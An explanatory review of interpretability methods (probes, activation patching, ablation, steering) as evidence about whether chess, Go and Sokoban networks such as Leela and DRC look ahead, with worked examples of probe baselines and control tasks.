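# Probes and causal interventions as evidence about game-playing neural networks

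## Background: the games, the networks and four ways of studying them

A neural network that plays chess, Go or Sokoban takes a position as input and outputs a move. In between, it computes many numbers layer by layer, called activations, which vary with the input. Interpretability researchers use these activations to work out how the network chooses its moves. Much of the research on game-playing networks is about whether a network chooses a move by working out what would follow it or by recognising a type of position and playing what usually works there. Either method can produce good moves, so good play alone is not enough to show which one the network used.

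Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe this as a choice between heuristics and look-ahead. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often a strong move. A network could learn to play forks from their shape on the current board, without computing anything about the next turn, and with enough heuristics like this it might play very well. A network that uses look-ahead would instead represent specific later moves in its activations and use them to choose its present move. A network can do both, and Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for some positions.

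Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tried to answer a similar question by studying behaviour. They wanted a network to handle unseen levels, learn from fairly little data and play better with more time to compute, and their Sokoban network did all three. They doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, whatever happens inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reply that complicated learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. Distinguishing planning from such heuristics requires examining the network's internal computation.

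Games make that easier than most domains do. The rules are short and complete, so a researcher can say exactly which moves are legal and what each one does. Programs can also compute the best play. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find optimal solutions to their levels, which took seconds to 15 minutes per level. A future move such as "rook to h4" is also a more definite label than a description such as "aggressive style", because it is clearly right or wrong. The label can be the best move or the move the network goes on to make, which a researcher finds out by letting it finish the level.

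### Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. In competition it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure outside the network that tries out many continuations. Interpretability researchers switch off the search and keep only the policy network, which they call Leela. It takes one board and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The network is strong even without search. A bot that ran a slightly smaller version this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

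Leela learned from games in which an earlier network played with tree search. For each position, it was trained to predict the share of the search devoted to each move. Training therefore pushed the network to match the results of a search, but it did not determine whether the network would look ahead to do so.

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one representation for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each word or word fragment. Each representation is a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates by adding to each number. Information passes between squares through attention heads, 24 in each layer. For every ordered pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much the first square receives from the second, so each head has 64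 × 64 = 4,096 weights for each board position.

At the end, the network turns each square's list into two vectors, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its destination. The score of a move from square a to square b is the dot product

score(a → b) = s_a · t_b,

where s_a is the source vector of a and t_b the target vector of b. Leela then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. (Pawn promotions need some extra machinery.)

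So in the last layer, what the network has computed about a move must be stored on that move's two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds for future moves in the middle layers, and tested this in their experiments. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the design and lists as one of its main benefits that every activation belongs to a square and every attention weight to a pair of squares. This helps researchers decide where to look, but it doesn't guarantee what they will find there, because attention mixes information between squares from the first layer on, and the list for h4 can hold information about any part of the board.

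The original Leela network takes the last eight board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues needed to run it on slightly altered positions, and it is hard to invent a believable history for an altered position. Before their experiments, they therefore briefly retrained the network to play from the current position alone, with no loss of strength.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player cannot pull a box, or push one that has a wall or another box behind it. The level ends when every box is on a target, or after around 120 steps.

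Some mistakes are permanent because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box to the right, the player must stand on its left. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the player cannot stand on those sides to push it out, and the walls block pushes from the other two. *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives pushing a box into a corner as its example of an irreversible move. Other mistakes are harder to see. A box against an outer wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is lost if that wall has no free target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the way for the next box. A player who takes the first available reward will often make the level unsolvable three moves before the mistake becomes apparent.

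Most of this work studies the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step of the game to the next, whereas Leela starts afresh with every board. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, arranges that state as a grid and updates each square from the 3 by 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The name DRC(3,3) means that the network has three such layers and runs them three times for each action. Each run is called an internal tick, and together the three ticks give the network nine layers of computation in sequence before it acts. The state of each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square on the board. The top layer's output also feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and a summary of the whole board reaches every square at once, so information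 can cross the board without passing from neighbour to neighbour.

DRC learns by trial and error from rewards, using model-free reinforcement learning. It earns points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and loses a little with every step. It has no built-in model of the rules or search procedure, so any planning it does is learned.

The Sokoban papers examine more than one trained network. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 8 by 8 symbolic boards, and it solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the easiest set. Taufeeque and colleagues trained another for about eight times as long on 10 by 10 images, in which the outer ring is always wall. That network has 1.29 million parameters, about 1/85 as many as Leela. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

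### The chess puzzles

Positions where a simple rule is enough to find the best move are poor tests of look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each puzzle, the player to move has only one winning move. Each comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, which is at least three moves long. A move here means one turn by one player, so the 3rd move is the solver's second turn.

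They then filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They removed puzzles where the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They also removed puzzles where Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect the best line to be represented inside the network. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, since the 3rd move is hard to predict when the opponent has several plausible replies. About 22,500 puzzles remained, one in forty. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a handful of puzzles and did not tune them on their later results.

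Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. The moves usually share a square because the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Findings on this set therefore concern hard, forcing and often sacrificial positions that Leela already solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, reapplied the same criteria and got 23,601 positions. They also built a companion set of 8,648 positions in which the right move appears in Leela's intermediate layers but is not its final choice.

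### Four methods on one position

A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues can illustrate all four methods. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The network's input is only the starting position, before the knight moves. Do its activations already contain information about the rook move, and does its choice of the knight move depend on that information?

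Probing tests whether the rook move can be read from Leela's activations. A researcher collects activations from thousands of puzzles and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the square where the 3rd move lands, without changing Leela. A linear probe has one weight vector w_k for each possible answer k and scores that answer by the dot product w_k · g with the activations g. If the probe predicts h4 here and is also accurate on puzzles outside its training set, the 3rd move is decodable.

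Activation patching needs a second board that differs from the first by one small change that spoils the knight move. The researcher runs Leela on the altered board and saves the activations, then runs it on the original board and overwrites one part of the activations, such as the list for h4 in layer 10, with the saved version. Researchers usually measure the effect as the fall in the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the knight move. A fall of 2 takes p from 50% to 12%, or from 90% to 55%.

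Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting it to zero. In this position, a researcher might zero the one attention weight through which a particular head carries information from h4 to g6, and see whether the network rates the knight move lower. Ablation needs no second board, but it is less precise than patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zeroing disturbs everything the component carried, while patching swaps only what differs between the two inputs.

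In steering, researchers push the activations in a chosen direction and predict the result beforehand. For example, they could take the altered board, where the knight move no longer works, and add the direction that a probe associates with "the 3rd move lands here" to the list for h4. They would predict that this makes the knight move more likely. Bush and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in Sokoban to try to send the agent down a longer route than usual.

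### Present, used, part of an algorithm

These methods do not all support the same conclusion. A good probe result supports the claim that the information is present in the network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, Leela's activations could carry "rook to h4" as a by-product of some other computation, without the network using it.

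Whether the network uses the information is a separate question, which researchers test by changing the activations and seeing whether the move changes as it should. "Uses" can mean that the information is necessary, so that the behaviour breaks without it, or that it is sufficient, so that putting it back restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda match these meanings to the two directions of patching. Copying activations from the altered board's run into the original run tests necessity, and copying them from the original run into the altered one tests sufficiency.

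The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component fires only when both A and B are intact. Damaging A stops it, so A is necessary, but repairing A in a run where B is also broken does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, damaging just one has no effect, so a test for necessity finds nothing, although repairing either one in a run where both are broken restores the component. If Leela stored the rook move in two places and needed only one, patching h4 alone might have little effect, but that would not show that h4 plays no role. Jenner and colleagues patch from the altered board into the original, so they test necessity, and only for information that differs between the two boards.

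The claim that the information is part of a particular algorithm is stronger still. Suppose that spoiling the information at h4 does disrupt Leela's choice of the knight move. That patching result would fit two explanations. Leela may have looked ahead along a single line, finding the rook's mate and then the knight move that makes it possible. Or it may have generated several lines, evaluated each one and picked the best, which is how Taufeeque and colleagues define search in their 2024 paper. For Bush and colleagues, planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence, but it does not require an explicit model of the game. To identify the algorithm, a researcher has to show its steps. The *Path Channels* paper tries to do this by tracing which weights in DRC extend a box's route from one square to the next.

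An algorithm can run inside a network without determining what the network does. In the companion puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, Leela shows all the signs of look-ahead but still plays a different move.

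## Decodability: what a probe measures and which baselines it needs

To find out whether Leela's activations already contain "rook to h4" before the knight has moved, a researcher can train a linear probe, which scores each possible answer k by the dot product of its weights w_k with the activations g. Researchers call this score the logit, l_k = w_k · g, and the answer with the highest logit is the probe's prediction. During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1,

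p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j),

and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the correct answers get high probabilities.

For a yes-or-no label, one weight vector w and one constant b are enough. The probability of "yes" is then σ(w · g + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a numerical label c, such as an engine's score for a position, the probe's prediction ĉ is simply w · g + b. Researchers usually grade numerical predictions by

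r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

which compares the probe's squared errors with the errors of always answering the average, c̄. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than the average gets 0.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. On the raw chessboard, it can count White's queens by adding the 64 numbers that mark whether one stands on each square, but it can't determine whether a rook attacks a queen, because that depends on the combination of where both pieces stand and what is between them. If a linear probe can decode the attack from a middle layer, the network has already combined those facts by that layer.

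### What the score estimates

Researchers score a probe on examples held out of its training. This score is not quite a measure of how much information the activations contain. A network computes its activations from its input, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. In a chess puzzle, for example, the board and the rules already determine where the rook will land. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, give the example of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder for a person to understand.

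A network's layers can put information into a form that is easier to extract. A linear probe's score estimates how much of it can be extracted with a weighted sum of activations. In the published version of the same paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) connect this to predictive V-information, which measures how much information can be extracted with limited computing power. When only linear functions are allowed, V-information is proportional to the r² of the best possible linear probe. A probe trained on limited data will usually score slightly lower.

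### Macro F1 and a worked example

Plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, as in the Sokoban experiments of Bush and colleagues. They gave every square of the board two labels. The agent direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the box direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. If that doesn't happen again before the level ends, the label is NEVER. NEVER is by far the most common label because the agent doesn't return to most squares or push a box off them. If the four directions are about equally common, their class-by-class results imply that about nine in ten squares have the box label NEVER.

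They therefore graded their probes by macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the squares in that class that the probe finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

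Suppose a test set has 1,000 squares, and the agent will push a box off 100 of them. A researcher compares a baseline that gives the same answer for every square, a probe on the network's activations, and a probe on the raw input.

| Method | Pushed squares found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "never" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Probe on activations | 60 | 40 | 92% | 0.78 |
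| Probe on raw input | 70 | 30 | 94% | 0.83 |

The probe on the activations answers "pushed" 100 times and is right 60 times, so its precision, recall and F1 for that class are all 0.6. For "never" all three are 860/900, or 0.96, so its macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.78. The constant answer gets an F1 of 0.95 for "never" and 0 for "pushed". The activation probe is only slightly more accurate than the constant answer, but its macro F1 is much higher because it finds many of the "pushed" squares.

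However, the probe on the raw input does better still. This could easily happen in Sokoban, because a box that is not yet on a target will probably have to move, and the input shows where those boxes are. The 0.78 therefore gives no reason to think that the network has computed anything about the future. A researcher who compared it only with the 0.47 would seem to have found a prediction of future pushes inside the network.

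### Chess concepts in AlphaZero and Go terms

The first large probing studies of game-playing networks mostly looked for human concepts about the current position. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, the DeepMind chess system on which Leela is modelled. AlphaZero taught itself to play, without training on any human games. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with concepts that a program can compute. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which separately scores features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

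AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. For every concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer and at many points during the network's one million training steps. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The results form a grid that shows at which layer and when in training a concept becomes readable.

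For many concepts, the probe's score is low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and often stays low until around 32,000 training steps. After that it rises quickly through the early layers and levels off by about layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, McGrath and colleagues found an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. A probe can read simple piece counts from the input and from every layer at every point in training, so decoding them is no evidence of what AlphaZero learned. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, remain unreadable throughout.

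In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their probe labels from human comments on Go games. They collected 10,000 games with move-by-move comments from an online teaching archive and kept the 9,524 played on a full-sized board. The probe predicted from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given term, such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate players and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning.

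Tomlin and colleagues graded each probe by ROC AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gets 0.5. At the best layer, "pincer", a fairly simple corner pattern, reached 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, reached 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo, and "atari" reached 0.69 and 0.73. These labels are noisy because commentators leave out what every player can see and sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. When the researchers instead computed labels from the board with simple rules, such as calling four adjacent stones in a row a wall, the average AUC rose to 0.96 and 0.98.

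Tomlin and colleagues ran the same probes on 60 control words that are not Go terms. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari". They suggest that such words correlate with certain Go concepts. If so, the probe for a Go term may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself.

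### Leela's 3rd move

Jenner and colleagues probed for a future move. Let t₁ and t₃ stand for the squares where the 1st and 3rd moves land, g6 and h4 in the example puzzle, and let h_y be Leela's list of 768 numbers for square y after a given layer. The probe is bilinear, which means that it scores pairs of squares:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here U and V are learned matrices, each with 32 rows and 768 columns, and c is a learned bias. V compresses the list for g6 to 32 numbers, and U does the same for each of the 64 candidate squares. The dot product of the two compressed lists is the candidate's score. If h4 gets the highest score, the probe is right. Jenner and colleagues copied this form from how an attention head computes the weight between two squares.

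The probe therefore receives t₁ as an input. The researchers take t₁ from Leela's final output, and it is always the correct square because Leela solves every puzzle in the set. The probe then predicts where the 3rd move will land, given that the 1st move lands on g6. This helps the probe considerably at the early layers, because t₁ comes from the end of the network and Leela may not have selected g6 by then.

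They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela gets 15 ± 2%, and guessing uniformly among 64 squares would get 1.6%. A second bilinear probe, with its own matrices, then predicts the square the piece comes from, using the predicted t₃ in place of t₁.

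The formula leaves some doubt about what the probe has found, because the 3rd move would be decodable in either of two cases. The list for g6 may contain something that points to h4, or the list for h4 may contain a general mark, such as "a piece will land here soon", that the probe could read in much the same way whatever the first move was.

### DRC's agent and box directions

For DRC, Bush and colleagues used very small linear probes. To predict a square's label, the probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square after the last internal tick. With five classes, the probe has 160 weights. A larger version receives the 3 by 3 patch around the square and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained probes of the same shapes on the raw observation, which shows what stands on each square.

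Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five classes gives the following macro F1 scores.

| Label | Probe's view | Raw observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction | one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent direction | 3 by 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box direction | one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box direction | 3 by 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

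The single-square baseline for box direction shows why the choice of score matters. Its F1 is 0.96 for NEVER and 0 for up, down and left. When it predicts "right", it is correct 27% of the time, about as often as a random guess among four directions. The probe on layer 2 scores above 0.9 for every class.

Widening the view to nine squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the scores on the activations. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores information about a square mainly at that square's own position. They drew the same conclusion from probes with 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 views.

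### What each baseline excludes

A probe can score well for a reason other than the one the researcher has in mind (spurious decodability). Each baseline rules out some of these reasons.

Comparing a probe's score with chance rules out luck, and also rules out lopsided labels if the researcher works out what the best constant answer would score. McGrath and colleagues balanced their yes-or-no concepts so that guessing is right half the time, and rescaled the score so that 50% counts as zero. For Leela, 1.6% is probably too low a figure for chance, because pieces land on some squares more often than on others. Beating chance doesn't rule out any other explanation, including the one in the invented Sokoban example, where the answer was already available on the board.

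If a linear probe on the raw input does much worse than the probe on the activations, the label was not directly available to a linear probe in the input it received. The result therefore depends on how much of the input the probe receives. The one-square baseline for DRC receives one square of the observation, whereas the network's activations at that square can draw on the whole board. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.93 must come from this wider view. An untrained network would also spread information across the board and turn a few input numbers into many new combinations for the probe to use. The raw-input baseline can't show how much of the gap these effects account for.

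Probing an untrained network with the same architecture helps show how much of a probe's accuracy depends on what the network has learned. Jenner and colleagues' probe gets 92% on the trained Leela network but only 15% on a random copy, with the same number of weights and the same first move as a hint. They argue that the probe alone therefore can't account for the 92%, which seems right. The 15% is still about nine times the accuracy of a uniform guess, so part of the answer must be available from the board and the first move without any learned chess knowledge.

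The raw input can be a harder baseline to beat than an untrained network, because random layers can scramble the input and make a label less readable than it was on the board. Both baselines are therefore worth running. McGrath and colleagues included both in their grids, with the raw input as layer 0 and the untrained network as training step 0. A bilinear probe on Leela's raw input, with the same hint, would be a useful addition to the 15% figure.

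Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, probed the evaluation network of a recent version of Stockfish. They found that subtracting the untrained network's score did little to help predict how much a concept mattered for playing strength. The untrained baseline can still show that training made a concept readable, even though this doesn't show that the concept is important.

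#### Control tasks

Even with a trained network, the probe might be learning the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in ELMo, a language model. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

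selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's result is weaker evidence about ELMo, despite its slightly higher accuracy on the real task, because its control score suggests it could memorize almost anything. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

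Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognize.

They also tested bilinear probes on a task that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The bilinear probe got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. Leela's probe is much more constrained, with 32 rows in each matrix compared with the default of 1,000 in these experiments, but a bilinear form does not guarantee that a probe won't memorize.

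In games, a control task should attach its random labels to something that recurs across positions. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number drawn separately for each position, and the score was zero everywhere. This was to be expected, because the test positions were new and memorizing the training numbers could not help. Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur. A chess equivalent might assign a random square to each combination of moving piece and first target square, and train the bilinear probe to predict that square instead of the 3rd move.

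A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a standard baseline and takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes moved from a trained language model to a random one. Control accuracy thus depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Low accuracy might mean that the probe has little capacity to memorize, or only that the activations make words hard to tell apart.

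#### Weaker networks and correlated features

An untrained network has no knowledge of chess, so a probe might do better on a trained network only because that network has learned which squares tend to matter. A weaker trained network is a better baseline. If a probe read the 3rd move equally well from a network that plays badly, ordinary positional knowledge would be enough to explain the result.

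At an earlier stage, Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network, Little Demon 2, to remove puzzles that were easy for it. This filtering makes it less likely that the 3rd move is obvious from simple patterns, but it does not measure how well a probe could read that move from Little Demon 2's activations. Even if such a probe scored low, Leela might still rely on heuristics too complex for so small a network.

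Earlier versions of the same network are a convenient substitute because they share its architecture. AlphaZero after 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against its version from 16,000 steps, and many concepts start to become readable at around the same point. Bush and colleagues probed DRC after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million steps of play. Its agent and box directions became readable mostly early in training, and at 50 million steps the probe scores were still somewhat below those of the finished network. Learning clearly matters in both cases, but playing strength and readability could improve together without either depending on the other.

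None of these baselines rules out the possibility that the probe is detecting a different feature the network has learned, which correlates with the target. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on new positions does not help, because the correlation will usually hold there too. Among the test positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its most extreme errors, they found 12 where the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. The probe seems to have relied partly on the possibility of capturing the queen, which usually goes with a good score but is misleading halfway through an exchange of queens.

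### Simple or complex probes

The control tasks suggest using weak probes, because a strong one may compute the answer itself. For example, a probe of unlimited size, given the raw board, could be a complete chess engine. It would predict the 3rd move almost perfectly but reveal nothing about Leela.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the activations R,

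I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activations. A real probe q has an average prediction error, its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), that is never smaller than H(T | R). It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

The better the probe, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. So if the researcher wants to know the mutual information, the best-performing probe is always the right choice, however complex it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because there is no difference between the two.

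The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues also argue that it would make perfect probing give the same answer for nearly any network, trained or untrained. By the data processing inequality, a language model's activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, and under mild assumptions they contain exactly as much. They conclude that the field needs a formal account of how easy information is to extract. Ease of extraction also seems to be the quantity of interest for game-playing networks, since the board already determines the 3rd move and the open question is whether Leela has computed it.

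Pimentel and colleagues also propose a baseline called a control function, which removes some of the information from the activations. The gain is how much more the full activations reveal. When they reduced the activations of the language model BERT to the identity of each word, the full activations revealed more about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In practice, this approach may differ little from Hewitt and Liang's. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the gain and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity have very similar errors when both use cross-entropy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead grades a probe by how compactly it allows the labels to be described, counting the probe's complexity against it, and argues that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

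Weak probes can miss information that the activations contain. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of 64 activations, one per square, in which a positive value marks an enemy queen that AlphaZero can capture. Together these activations identify every capturable queen, but a probe forced to keep most of its weights at zero may use only the squares where queens are most often in danger and so miss capturable queens on other squares.

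Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated such a failure in an experiment where they could check the answer. They used an autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input, which here was a chess position written as 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. Its layers narrow to 64 and then 32 units, and widen again to 768. After training, it reproduced positions with 99.7% accuracy. At each stage of training, they probed both the 32-unit layer and the reconstructed board for two simple facts: whether White has a queen, and whether a white queen stands on its starting square.

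The autoencoder computes the reconstructed board from the 32 units alone, so any fact that a probe can read from the reconstruction must also be present in those units. As training went on, the linear probe's accuracy on the reconstruction rose or stayed at 100%. On the 32-unit layer, its accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, for both facts. The network was encoding the same information in a form that a linear probe could no longer read. A researcher who saw only the 32-unit curve would wrongly conclude that the network was gradually losing information about the queen. A small neural-network probe, with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, followed the true trend more closely.

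Pálsson and Björnsson call the scenario somewhat contrived, and squeezing a whole chess position into 32 numbers is extreme. But a similar curve appears in AlphaZero. In well-trained versions of the network, the linear scores for threats and for differences in material peak at an early layer and then drop sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may either discard the information after using it or store it in a nonlinear form. A linear probe can't distinguish these possibilities, but a nonlinear probe might if the researcher also ran it on the raw input and on an untrained network, to measure how much of the answer the probe could compute without the trained network.

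## Information that can be read out but is not used

A successful probe makes it tempting to conclude something about how the network chooses its moves. For Leela, the argument would run like this:

1. A probe predicts where the 3rd move will land, and it is accurate on puzzles outside its training set.
2. The probe does far better on Leela than on its baselines.
3. Leela therefore learned to hold information about the 3rd move.
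4. Leela therefore uses that information to choose the 1st move.

Good baselines can support the argument up to step 3. Step 4 also assumes that a trained network holds only information it uses, which isn't always true. The assumption has some appeal because training doesn't reward a computation that never affects the network's outputs, but ordinary training doesn't reliably remove such a computation if it does no harm. Activations can come to carry unused information in several ways.

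### By-products

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from written sequences of Othello moves, without being shown a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that the network's activations encode the board. A linear probe can read the state of each square if the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited version, so it uses the board to choose its predictions. On any given turn, though, the network also represents many squares that have no effect on which moves are legal.

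Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) investigated where these unused features come from in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They split each training update into three parts. Direct learning improves the prediction of the next move. Pre-caching improves later predictions, which can use information the network stored earlier. Circuit sharing happens because the network applies the same weights on every turn, so a computation that helps on turn 30 also runs on turn 12. They then estimated how far each part had moved the network towards its final representation of a square.

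For squares that didn't matter to the next move, direct learning had no clear effect (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74 on the paper's scale). The intervals for circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) and pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) were entirely above zero. Pre-cached information may still be used for a later move, but circuit sharing can produce information that has no use on the turn when a probe reads it.

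Leela processes each board from scratch, so it can't store information for later turns. But it applies the same weights to all 64 squares, so a computation that helps on the squares around a threatened king would also run elsewhere on the board. A probe might read the results there even if no move depended on them.

### Correlated features

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that is correlated with its label. For example, a probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations relied partly on whether White could capture a queen. AlphaZero may well use the possibility of a queen capture, but the probe's success does not show that it uses Stockfish's total score.

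The same thing could happen with Leela's 3rd move. In the example puzzle, h4 is a square from which a rook can attack the black king. Leela might represent such squares to evaluate the king's safety. Because the puzzles contain many forcing attacks, a probe could often find the 3rd move's target from this representation, even if Leela had not computed the sequence of moves that leads there.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests whether probes on the activations of game-playing language models may only be combining separate observations that the model has stored. It compares the probes with a linear predictor that receives only the observable features of the game. The predictor does nearly as well as the probes on the opponent's strategy, so those probes may only be combining stored observations. On the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium strategies, the predictor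 stays at chance while the probes do well. This makes that explanation less likely for these two labels, but it doesn't show that the models use this information when they play.

### Information that later layers ignore

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, studied 24 transformers that learned chess from written move sequences and, like Othello-GPT, never received a board. For each model, a linear probe read the contents of every square from the last layer. If the models used this decoded board to choose their moves, moves that cause the probe to misread the board should also lead the models to make illegal moves.

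To test this, the researchers built an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's board least accurate. Against a model trained to predict the next move in ten million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 54% of games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67% of games, and one that picked the moves after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply did so in 97%.

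For models trained on the three largest datasets, at least 80% of the illegal moves forced by the opponent that tried to confuse the probe were also illegal on the board the probe decoded. In those cases, the model played an illegal move even though its last layer held the information needed to reject it.

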